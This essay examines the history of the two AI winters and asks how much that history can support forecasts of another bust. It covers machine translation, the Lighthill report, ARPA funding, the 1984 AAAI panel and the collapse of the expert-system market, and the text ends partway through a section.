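# AI winters in researchers' memory, and what they are worth as evidence for forecasts

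## The AI winter story and the forecast drawn from it

An AI winter is a period in which funding, jobs and interest in artificial intelligence fall sharply and stay low. Standard histories of the field describe two, and people inside and outside the field have long argued over whether a third is coming.

The story students usually hear begins with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gave AI its name. Most of the field's founders worked on symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit symbols and hand-written rules, and the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) provided most of the American funding. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machine translation went so badly that in 1966 a report by an official committee, ALPAC, ended US government funding for it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky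 and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of the simplest neural networks (programs of many simple connected units that learn from examples), and work on such networks nearly stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning report on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. Funding dried up in both Britain and the United States, and the first winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Interest then turned to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, for instance to diagnose blood infections. Companies rushed to buy them, Japan and the United States launched large government programmes, and by 1985 investment had reached about a billion dollars a year. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran much of this software, collapsed because ordinary workstations had caught up. The expert systems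 failed on cases outside their rules and cost too much to maintain. Governments withdrew their funding, and the second winter ran from about 1987 to 1993 or later. Interest returned after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals in an image-recognition contest.

Stanford's AI course slides, *General: AI history*, date the first winter from the 1966 cut in funding for machine translation, and the lecturer wrote of the second that "it seemed like history was repeating itself." *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues, 2018) describes the same two winters to British researchers, funders and policymakers. A University of Central Florida slide on the first winter ends with "Won't be the last." That lecturer may have meant only that the second winter came later in the lecture, but a student who hears the line during a boom can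 just as easily take it for a prediction.

### Four things that can fall

Whether an AI winter is coming, or whether one came in 1974, depends on what has to decline for a period to count as a winter. Most writers start with funding. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a winter as a drop of half or more in annual global investment in AI, and excludes a loss of excitement without a loss of funding. Even this definition leaves some ambiguity, because the money comes from several sources. A defence agency can stop funding a university laboratory in the same year that companies hire all of its graduates.

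The number of researchers, students and job openings in AI can grow while funding tightens. The 1970s are an example. ARPA had funded a few elite laboratories fairly informally, but in the years usually counted as the first winter it began asking them for a direct military justification. Over roughly the same period, membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Members did not necessarily have jobs in AI, and Haigh presents the count only as a first step, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were leaving the field.

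After a bust, researchers may continue the same work but stop calling it AI. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) lists this among the marks of a winter, with proposals offering "machine intelligence" or "decision support" instead. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024), in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the basic idea behind expert systems returned to the market in the 1990s as "business logic". This relabelling also distorts the other measurements, because a count of grants, papers or job advertisements containing the words "artificial intelligence" will show a collapse even if every researcher continues the same work.

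Finally, the programs may stop getting better. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, define a winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress. The years after 1987 fit the progress part of that definition badly. Grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, but Haigh also finds a good deal of technical success in those years. In 1988 Judea Pearl published his book on Bayesian networks, which let programs reason with probabilities instead of the fixed rules earlier programs had used. By the end of the 1990s home computers could transcribe continuous speech, and from 1996 commercial machines used a neural network from Bell Laboratories to read the digits on cheques.

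Disappointment can also occur without a fall in funding. According to *The prospect of an AI winter*, self-driving cars missed the dates their makers had promised and public interest cooled, but the companies still raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average of the preceding decade.

Two people can therefore agree on the facts about 1995 but disagree about whether it was an AI winter, because one is judging funding and the other progress. Likewise, "There will be another winter" could mean any of four predictions, some of which are much more likely to come true than others.

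### The forecast as an argument

In steps, the reasoning that leads from the story to the forecast is short:

1. Past AI booms ended in busts.
2. AI is in a boom now.
3. The present boom is like the past ones in what matters, that is, in whatever made them end.
4. So the present boom will probably end in a bust.

This is an argument from experience, so all three premises could be true and the boom could still last. How much the premises change the probability of a bust depends on how many past cases there are and how closely they match the present one.

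Forecasters take the *outside view* when they predict a case from the record of similar cases instead of from its own details. A couple planning a new kitchen take the outside view when they estimate how long the work will take from their neighbours' kitchens instead of from the builder's schedule. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar. The couple might use kitchens in their street or every job their builder has done, and the two classes may give very different answers. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred within the class. If eight of ten neighbours' kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness is 80 per cent. In the argument about AI, past AI booms are the reference class, and premise 1 gives the base rate.

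A *prior* is what someone believes before looking at the evidence about a particular case. The *cyclical prior* is the expectation, before looking at present evidence, that a bust will follow an AI boom. Similarly, a gardener might keep the tomatoes indoors through a warm April, without checking the weather forecast, because warm Aprils have turned cold before. A prior need not come from a base rate, which is a count of past cases.

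It may have come from *collective memory*, which is what a group holds to be its past, including events that most of its members did not live through. A family may keep cash in the house because a bank failed in a great-grandmother's day. Similarly, someone who finished a doctorate in AI in 2020 knows about 1974 and 1987 from other people. Haigh writes that any slowdown in ARPA money hit hardest at the famous laboratories, whose staff and graduates were the most likely to "give keynotes, write memoirs, and shape the collective memory of the ...". If that is right, the field remembers the 1970s as the hardest-hit laboratories experienced them, and a prior built on that memory will be higher than the record justifies.

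### What would support each premise

The evidence for premise 1 comes from agency budgets, membership rolls, conference attendance and company accounts. It also depends on what counts as a winter, and sources disagree about this more than the tidy version of the story suggests. Senator puts the first winter between the mid-1970s and 1980 and the second between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. The Stanford lecturer starts the first in 1966. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) extends the second to two decades and rejects the first altogether, which would leave premise 1 with only one case. He adds that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so even the winter he accepts may have been largely British and American.

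Pitkäranta and Hyvönen give a reason to think the count of past AI booms may be too low. They gathered sixteen published illustrations of AI's ups and downs, put them on a scale from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest), and found that together they show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. None of the sixteen marks the Semantic Web, a project to make the World Wide Web readable to reasoning programs, although research on it boomed between 2000 and 2010 and drew directly on symbolic AI. The standard classification of computer science places the Semantic Web under information systems. If it had been placed under AI, that decade might have counted as another boom.

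Premise 2 requires measurements of the present and is the easiest of the three to support. Senator counted the papers at the annual AAAI conference, a leading AI meeting, whose titles mention large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He also compares the estimate of about $1 billion invested in 1985 with more than $252 billion in corporate AI investment in 2024. Inflation accounts for little of the difference. These figures establish a boom, meaning a steep rise, but not a bubble, which is a rise beyond what the thing is worth. Calling the boom a bubble in the premise assumes the conclusion.

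Premise 3 is harder because it needs an account of why the earlier booms ended, and explanations differ. Senator blames excitement that ran ahead of careful analysis. On that view, a forecaster should compare what AI companies promise today with what their products do. Haigh gives three reasons why the early field was so vulnerable to the whims of government agencies: a few laboratories did most of the work, computers were expensive, and the research had no clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors. A forecaster who accepts this explanation would want to know who pays for AI now and how many of those funders could leave at once.

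In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) distinguish limits on what a method can represent, on the computation it takes to train or run, and on the data it needs before anyone has grounds to trust its results. They call it a "winter regime" when at least two of these limits bind at once under realistic budgets. The simplest neural network, which adds up its weighted inputs and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold, illustrates the limit on representation. Suppose it should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and no when neither or both are. With neither on, the sum is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each input alone must push the sum past the threshold, but then both together push it further and the network answers yes again, so no choice of weights gives the right answer in every case. Noguer i Alonso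 and Pacheco Aznar argue that such theorems show the old methods were fragile but did not by themselves cause the winters. A forecaster who follows them would ask whether today's methods face limits that are as tight.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models AI winters in terms of supply and demand as a new technology spreads. When demand recovers quickly, investors race to meet it, supply rises sharply, and a bust follows. Each cycle is generally larger than the last. The paper acknowledges that economics alone did not produce the historical winters. But if this mechanism is at work today, a bust could happen without the technology failing, so good laboratory results are less reassuring than they would be under the other explanations.

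*The prospect of an AI winter* shows how much the forecast depends on premise 3. It accepts both past winters, with their usual dates, but gives only a 5 per cent chance of another by 2030. It argues that the earlier booms ended because AI failed to produce formidable results, and that by 2023 AI was producing them. The post is a reply to William Eden, who forecast a winter largely without relying on history. He argued that AI systems were too unreliable and inscrutable, that hardware would stop them from improving much, and that they would not make enough money. Because Eden reasoned from the details of the case rather than taking an outside view, his forecast could be right even if the two-winter story were entirely false, and evidence about the 1970s does nothing to refute it.

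The forecast's conclusion, a "bust", can mean any of the four things that "winter" can, and Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, expectations fail, funding dries up and a winter follows, as with expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly until people know what the technology is good for and use it as one component among others. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator thinks, and hopes, that realism is by far the most likely path for today's AI, although he wrote his paper to draw lessons from a bust. Even after a crash, different measures can disagree about whether there was a winter. Investors fled when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, and judged by annual investment alone, the following years might well have counted as an internet winter, although more people went online than ever before.

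## What happened to AI research between 1966 and 1980

The usual account of the first AI winter combines five events: a report on machine translation in 1966, a book on neural networks in 1969, a law about American military research, a British report in 1973 and the end of a speech programme in 1976. Different people in two countries were responsible for these events, and they had different reasons. The law, at least, had nothing to do with whether AI was working.

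### Machine translation

From the mid-1950s the US government paid for research on computer translation, mainly from Russian. In October 1963 the three sponsors (the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation) asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher.

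Much of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is about the market for translation. The committee found no shortage of translators, because the US Employment Service had about 500 registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. Computers did not save money either, because people had to correct the output. The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for translations by outside contractors. Uncorrected output was hard to read. One system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" and left the word for rats in Russian. The committee pointed out that a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable sentences than the systems of ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a retrospective on the report, considers that comparison unfair because the 1954 program's makers had built it to handle only a small set of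 sentences.

The committee put government spending on machine translation and related work at $19.8 million over about a decade. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, since the total includes computer equipment, research abroad and the committee's own $59,000 cost. Some funding had ended before the committee reported. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $1.5 million in 1959, $561,000 in 1962, just over $2 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965. Georgetown University's project, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963. By the time Nelson (1967) covered the report for the journal *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects.

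Some research continued after 1966, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins still holds that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but he gives no annual totals after 1966 that would show how steeply it fell.

The committee wanted research on language to continue. After the report, Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works. That was more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year, even by the committee's own high estimate. If the National Science Foundation had paid the full amount, total spending on computers and language might have risen.

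ALPAC is good evidence that sponsors will drop an application that costs more than the people it was supposed to replace. It is much weaker evidence of a winter in AI as a whole, because machine translation was one application among several and ARPA was still funding the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously.

### Perceptrons

The perceptron was the best known of the early neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt developed it in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Minsky and Papert, both at MIT, published proofs of what the simplest of these networks could not do.

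*Perceptrons* was a work of mathematics, not advice to a funding agency, and it is hard to say how much funding was lost because of it. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, mentions the Navy's support for Rosenblatt but not how much it was or when it ended. The book's own effect is also hard to isolate, because Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who ran the three leading American AI laboratories, all preferred symbolic AI to neural networks anyway.

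The leading AI textbooks had dropped all mention of neural networks by the early 1980s, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Haigh from 2023. Researchers who still worked on them used other names, such as "pattern recognition". The 1970s may well have been a winter for those researchers, but they lost out to other AI researchers, including Minsky. Histories that list *Perceptrons* alongside the blows to AI funding treat a shift from one kind of AI to another as a loss to the whole field.

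### ARPA's money

The few laboratories that ARPA supported informally in the 1960s had close ties to the agency. J. C. R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT large sums of ARPA money, returned to its faculty, and later went back to ARPA for a second term.

Congress made this harder to continue. During the Vietnam War, many of its members worried that the military had too much power over university research, and they passed a law, which Haigh dates to 1973, that barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. The Mansfield Amendment had already imposed a similar test on the whole Defense Department in 1969, so the pressure on the laboratories probably began well before 1974, when the first winter is supposed to have started. Responsibility for basic research increasingly moved to the National Science Foundation, until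 then a minor source of money for AI.

The restriction covered every subject ARPA supported, and disappointment with AI was not why Congress imposed it. AI was unusually vulnerable because it depended heavily on one agency.

Disappointment is a more plausible explanation for the end of the speech understanding programme. ARPA started it in 1971 to produce programs that could follow connected speech, and ended it after five years without funding the next stage that researchers had hoped for. By then Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, had met the main target of understanding sentences from a vocabulary of about a thousand words. But it needed a limited grammar and a great deal of computing, and a military sponsor could understandably have found that unimpressive. Even so, ARPA's decision not to renew the programme does not necessarily mean it had lost faith in the field.

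Haigh gives no annual figures for ARPA's spending on AI in the 1970s, and without them we cannot tell whether the total fell or the same money came with more conditions. American prices also roughly doubled between 1970 and 1980, so a grant that stayed the same in dollars would have lost about half its purchasing power.

### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, Britain's main source of money for university science, wanted his help in deciding on requests for AI funding. Lighthill worked on his survey of AI for 39 days, charged £491.40, and finished it in 1972.

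Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for factories. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the bridge between them, included building robots, and most AI researchers would have called it AI. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes how Lighthill valued computing where it served industry or the study of the mind but saw little worth in "pure" AI. McCarthy replied that most AI researchers would lose intellectual contact with Lighthill as soon as they took his categories seriously.

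Lighthill also had a technical objection, the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program that proves theorems has ten possible moves at each step. It may have to search a million sequences to find a proof of six steps, and ten million to find a proof of seven. A computer ten times as fast can therefore search for proofs only one step longer in the same time. The problem was real, and during the 1970s computer scientists showed that many of the tasks AI researchers had chosen belonged to a class for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow.

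Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, draws on Lighthill's papers to give two reasons for the report's conclusions. The council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was apparently independent. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Robots built to explore intelligence in general were therefore unlikely to satisfy him, however well they worked.

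Haigh, who cites Agar, makes the stronger claim that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, the most important centre for AI in Britain. A steer does not necessarily imply that purpose. But a letter Lighthill wrote in 1982, which Agar quotes, suggests that he saw Michie as a large part of the problem. Lighthill claimed that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with the main work going well "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

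Others who knew the field agreed with Lighthill, which makes it harder to dismiss his report as a biased attack. The council published it in 1973 as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report*, with comments from four other researchers. One of them, the computer scientist Roger Needham, basically accepted the conclusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, objected only that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software.

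Michie, the fourth commentator, was still objecting in 1990. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, he points out that the council's own computing committee had reviewed the subject in June 1972 and chosen machine intelligence as one of three areas for more support. Flowers had commissioned Lighthill separately, on a personal basis, and Lighthill's advice prevailed. FREDDY, the Edinburgh laboratory's robot, lost its support in February 1973, two months before the report came out. Lighthill had asked to see the robot during his visit but, according to Michie, did not want anyone to operate it or explain it to him. Michie writes that the collapse of funding then forced trained researchers to leave Britain, most of whom found places overseas.

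Michie ran the laboratory that suffered most, so his account should be discounted somewhat, and he gives no sums. Some AI research at Edinburgh also survived. Michie himself credits other groups there with founding its later cognitive science department and with starting the worldwide development of logic programming, in which programmers state facts and rules and let the computer draw the conclusions. But in 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI again and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which is hard to reconcile with Lighthill's claim that AI there had flourished.

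The report's effect outside Britain is less certain. Eleven American researchers, from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, wrote to Flowers about it in May 1973, but it is unclear whether it influenced anyone at ARPA. Haigh concludes that nobody has shown how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory caused an international fall in funding.

### Whether the field shrank

Haigh tried to test whether the first winter happened by counting members of SIGART. If AI declined after 1973, one would expect fewer people to take an interest in it. Membership doubled between 1969 and 1973, then almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978. It grew by about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and about 23 per cent a year afterwards.

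SIGART's membership grew more than fivefold between 1969 and 1978, while membership of the whole Association for Computing Machinery grew by less than half, so general growth in computing does not explain the rise. By 1978, one in eleven members of the association belonged to SIGART.

Haigh's other evidence is the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of digitised books. It stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. Over the same decade "cybernetics" and "automata", the names of two related subjects, became much less common.

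Neither measure is strong evidence about research funding. SIGART's members did not all work in AI, and its bulletin recognised a "diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" around the main laboratories. Books take years to write, so mentions in print lag behind events. Books that attack AI, several of which appeared in these years, also use the phrase as often as books that praise it. SIGART was an American group, so its growth is compatible with a severe decline in Britain.

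Even within the United States, membership and money could have moved in opposite directions. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. Suppose a few large laboratories together receive $10 million a year and a hundred small groups together receive $2 million. If the large laboratories lose half their money while the small groups double in number and in total funding, overall funding falls from $12 million to $9 million. Far more people would be working on AI, so a historian who looked only at membership would miss the cut.

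So Haigh has not shown that funding held up, but he does have other signs that the field was growing. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977, and in 1979 American researchers founded their own association. This evidence refutes the claim that researchers left AI in large numbers, but not the narrower claim that its best-known laboratories went through hard times.

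### What remains of the first winter

The case for keeping the word "winter" rests on those laboratories and on Britain. Money matters more than membership to a group that needs expensive computers, and in the 1970s few groups could attempt a robot or a speech system without a large sponsor. If the laboratories that had one lost support, the most ambitious research would have suffered even while the field grew.

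Haigh suspects that the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarship. That may be true of the dates 1974 to 1980, but the idea is older than the web. In 1990 Michie wrote of the "AI winter" that followed the Lighthill report in Britain. His winter does not match the standard dates, because he thought it might only then be nearing its end. It would then have lasted about seventeen years, through the boom of the 1980s. He also recalled that officials who launched a new British programme in that decade avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead.

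The number of researchers, one of the four things that can fall in an AI winter, did not fall in the United States. Britain lost researchers, but nobody seems to have counted how many. The name "artificial intelligence" did well in the United States, where the new association of 1979 adopted it, and badly in Britain. Progress fell far short of what Simon had promised, but it did not stop. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built their program for diagnosing blood infections, and companies copied its design in the next boom.

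The remaining definition is a fall in funding. In Britain, funding very probably fell, though by an unknown amount, after a decision that reflected both the council's wishes and Lighthill's view of what research is for. In the United States, the clearest fall was in machine translation, but it began about a decade too early to count as part of a 1970s winter. For American AI as a whole, the evidence supports stricter terms at a few leading laboratories, and perhaps less money. The 1970s therefore meet the funding definition in Britain, but no one has shown that they meet any of the four definitions in the United States. A forecaster who counts two general AI winters may have only one.

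## The 1984 warning and the collapse that followed

The evidence for a bust in the late 1980s is much stronger than for one in the 1970s. Researchers publicly discussed the possibility of a bust three years before it began. They were worried about a boom in expert systems. The transcript of their discussion contains one of the earliest printed uses of the phrase "AI winter".

### Expert systems and the money behind them

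An expert system consists of a set of rules and a program, called an inference engine, that applies them to a case. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum and his students built Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and then took out the medical rules. That left Emycin, a "shell" that other people could fill with rules on another subject. Knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Feigenbaum claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions, as Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM*.

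Most of these rules recorded what specialists did, but not why it worked. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explained that more ambitious programs, which reasoned from basic facts, were usually too slow for large practical problems, so only researchers used them. A program built from ready-made tactics was fast enough to be useful, but it had no other way to handle a case outside its rules.

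XCON was the most famous of the commercial systems. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and customers often ordered parts that did not work together or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders, and many attempts to automate their job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote an expert system that completed each order and worked out where the components should go in the cabinets. Haigh reports that the first release had 480 rules. Polit, a DEC employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that the version DEC received in 1980 had about 750.

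Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million for XCON and a related system together. DEC sold computers to AI laboratories, so its figure deserves some suspicion, but even the lower figure would have impressed other companies.

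Start-ups multiplied. Peter Hart, who co-founded one, recalled that a new one seemed to form every week. The products varied widely. *AI memories*, a first-hand recollection of the period, describes a man from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that a flight-pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the man had misspoken. Teknowledge was one of the best-known start-ups, and its standard demonstration was a program that chose a wine using about 40 rules.

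Governments also invested, largely in response to the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a campaign to present the project as a threat to the American economy, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and Europe with ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications and choosing self-driving vehicles as a test case. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers became faster.

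### What Drew McDermott described

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. Johnson (1984), in *Machinery of the Mind*, describes an exhibition hall where companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp demonstrated some of the field's first commercial products. Some senior researchers were already uneasy about the field's direction. McCarthy, then AAAI's president, had titled his 1983 message in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 4, No. 4) "Artificial Intelligence Needs More Emphasis on Basic Research".

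Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, chaired a panel at the conference on whether expectations had risen too high. *AI Magazine* printed the transcript as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). The other speakers were Mitch Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*; Ron Ohlander of DARPA; Roger Schank, also of Yale; B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University; and John McDermott, the designer of XCON. Marvin Minsky was not on the panel, though later accounts often include him. His name comes up only once, when Waldrop mentions meeting him that week at a seminar Isaac Asimov had organised.

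Drew McDermott opened by describing a worst case in which the Strategic Computing Initiative collapsed within five years because its vehicles failed to roll. The Fifth Generation would go nowhere, and the Japanese government would immediately leave computing. Every start-up would fail, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and everybody would hurriedly rename their projects.

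He added that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter". The phrase was a play on "nuclear winter", the theory, then much in the news, that smoke and soot from a nuclear war would block out the sun and cool the planet. Someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant a cut in funding for nuclear weapons.

Drew McDermott used "AI winter" in the sense of a nuclear winter, a catastrophe that people hope to prevent altogether. He was describing something that had not yet happened and that researchers could avoid "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He did not think the worst case very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". This origin matters for the cyclical prior, because anyone who thinks instead of ordinary winters, which come every year, will expect another AI winter.

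### How disappointment might turn into lost funding

Schank was more pessimistic. A former student had asked him whether doomsday was coming, and he had said yes. He thought press coverage and public opinion were irrelevant. The danger came from big business, and he described how it would work:

1. Large companies set up AI groups, but there are too few trained researchers to staff them.
2. The companies fill the groups with people who have read a book or worked on the edges of AI.
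3. The groups produce less than the companies expected.
4. The companies' presidents complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, above the people at DARPA who understand the research.
5. The government decides that AI is out of favour.

Schank said the groups might need more years than anyone had allowed, even if they were competent and the technology was sound. The later fame of the funding scenario has somewhat obscured his other worry, that researchers were leaving science for product development and the field could enter its "dark ages" even with plenty of money. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

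John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to lost funding. He considered four mistaken expectations a customer might have: that AI could already do almost anything, that a day's training was enough to build a system, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never make mistakes. In each case, he argued, the disappointed customer would become better informed and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of projects were useful.

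That proviso was the weak point. An audience member asked the panel to name expert systems, other than XCON, that had succeeded in daily use over the previous five years. John McDermott listed several but admitted that he did not know how much most of them were used or how much money they saved. The ones he could vouch for were at DEC, the company that used XCON. Another listener told him that, contrary to what he believed, the companies sending staff to one-day tutorials did have high expectations.

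Ohlander expected many failures and a shakeout among makers of specialised machines and expert systems, but he thought a few important successes would sustain interest. Government funding would continue and probably grow. He based this on three years at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, where practically every computing project he had looked at ran into trouble and the government kept buying anyway.

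### What the panel compared AI with

Chandrasekaran said people were drawing "all sorts of historical analogies" for AI, including one with machine translation, whose American funding had largely disappeared by the late 1960s. He rejected that comparison because he thought machine translation had rested on too few ideas and AI in 1984 was more robust. He thought biotechnology was closer. People had made incredible claims for it five years earlier, but the companies had not gone bust, and many had returned to solid research. He hoped AI would likewise spin off some technologies and leave researchers to get on with their work. At worst, he expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

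The printed version of his talk is unreliable in places. He complains that people think all AI needs is more of the same, and in the next sentence he appears to say that he too believes faster hardware "could do the trick". He almost certainly said that other people believed it. The comparison with biotechnology is less likely to be a misprint, because he returns to it later and gives reasons for it.

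His two analogies supported opposite forecasts, and he chose between them by judging how sound AI's ideas were. He based that judgement on the details of AI in 1984, so his outside view depended on an inside view. Biotechnology also had only a few years of commercial history, too little to show how its boom would end.

Audience members proposed other comparisons. A mathematician warned younger listeners that most high-technology fields go through booms and busts. In the early 1960s universities could not produce enough mathematicians with doctorates, and by the end of the decade many could not find work in mathematics. Someone else contrasted airships, which never became a major business, with television and the telephone, which took twenty to forty years to succeed. These reference classes came from other technologies and professions, and they gave no reason to think AI was especially prone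 to busts.

Only one exchange concerned an earlier cut within AI. A listener recalled DARPA's speech understanding programme of the 1970s, which people had seen as a failure, and the severe cutback in speech research that followed. The listener asked what would be different now that DARPA was funding speech research again. Ohlander, who had not been at the agency at the time of the cutback, replied that new priorities had displaced the programme and that most of DARPA's AI work had stayed intact. He put the chances of a repeat at "nil", partly because the agency's head, Robert Cooper, strongly supported AI.

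Cooper left DARPA in 1985, and within a few years new priorities displaced much of the Strategic Computing Initiative too. The listener's single past case from the same agency was a better guide than Ohlander's confidence in the present management. This slightly favours the outside view.

Nobody in the transcript says that AI as a whole had already been through a winter, though many of those present had worked through the 1970s and the subject of the session gave them every reason to mention one. Their silence fits Haigh's argument that there was no general winter in that decade, but does not prove it. Drew McDermott said the unease was strongest among people who had been in AI for more than about four years, and they may have been remembering hard times without describing them. Ohlander also spoke of a possible "retrenchment" to the conditions of four or five years earlier, so he evidently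 remembered the end of the 1970s as leaner. But he listed retrenchment as a milder outcome than the AI winter.

### The collapse

The market for Lisp machines was the first to collapse, in 1987, once ordinary workstations had caught up. Two companies that grew out of MIT had built the machines around processors designed for Lisp, the main programming language of American AI. Ohlander had predicted a shakeout in machines, and this part of his forecast was right.

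At the end of the same year DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. Several other parts of the Strategic Computing Initiative had also disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. The agency's leaders quietly dropped the initiative and moved computer research towards high-performance computing (very fast machines for numerical work). As Schank had predicted, companies were disappointed and government support fell. But Haigh does not mention company presidents complaining to the Secretary of Defense, as Schank had described, and DARPA had enough reasons of its own to cut back without that pressure.

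Expert systems declined more slowly, and the main reason for the decline was the cost of upkeep. DEC's products kept changing, so XCON's rules had to change too. Polit had already called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. The DEC engineers who took over XCON had no background in AI and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could run it themselves. DEC later put new staff through a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

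XCON grew to about 1,000 rules during that handover and to 2,500 a few years later. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, as Soloway and colleagues (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That is about twelve changed rules every working day. The program still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new programming language for its successor.

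By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year, including overheads, the total would have been about $9 million. That is well below even the lower estimate of what XCON saved, so the system probably still paid for itself. But a smaller company whose expert system saved $1 million a year and needed ten such people would have lost half a million. Expert systems were meant to replace scarce specialists, but the people who could maintain them were also scarce, and the boom had driven up their wages.

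Machine translation had failed in much the same way, because the program did part of a job and the human labour needed to make the result usable cost too much. Chandrasekaran was probably right that AI had more ideas behind it in 1984 than machine translation ever had, but the analogy he rejected turned out to fit the economics quite well.

Hype and inexperienced start-ups only partly explain the collapse. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and came to market at about the same time. Relational databases also began as a bold idea that some people thought impractical, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold them too. But companies could use them without hiring a team of rare specialists, and the best-known maker, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

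The downturn was hard to recognize at the time. In October 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market failed, a Los Angeles Times review of Feigenbaum's latest book, *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), still found "little doubt" that advances such as AI were dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked. American Express was one of its examples. That may well have been true for some large companies, even as the industry that sold the tools was failing.

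### Scoring the worst case

Drew McDermott gave his scenario five years, until 1989, to happen. Almost none of it came true if its "every" and "anything" are taken literally. The verdicts below allow for exaggeration and ignore the deadline.

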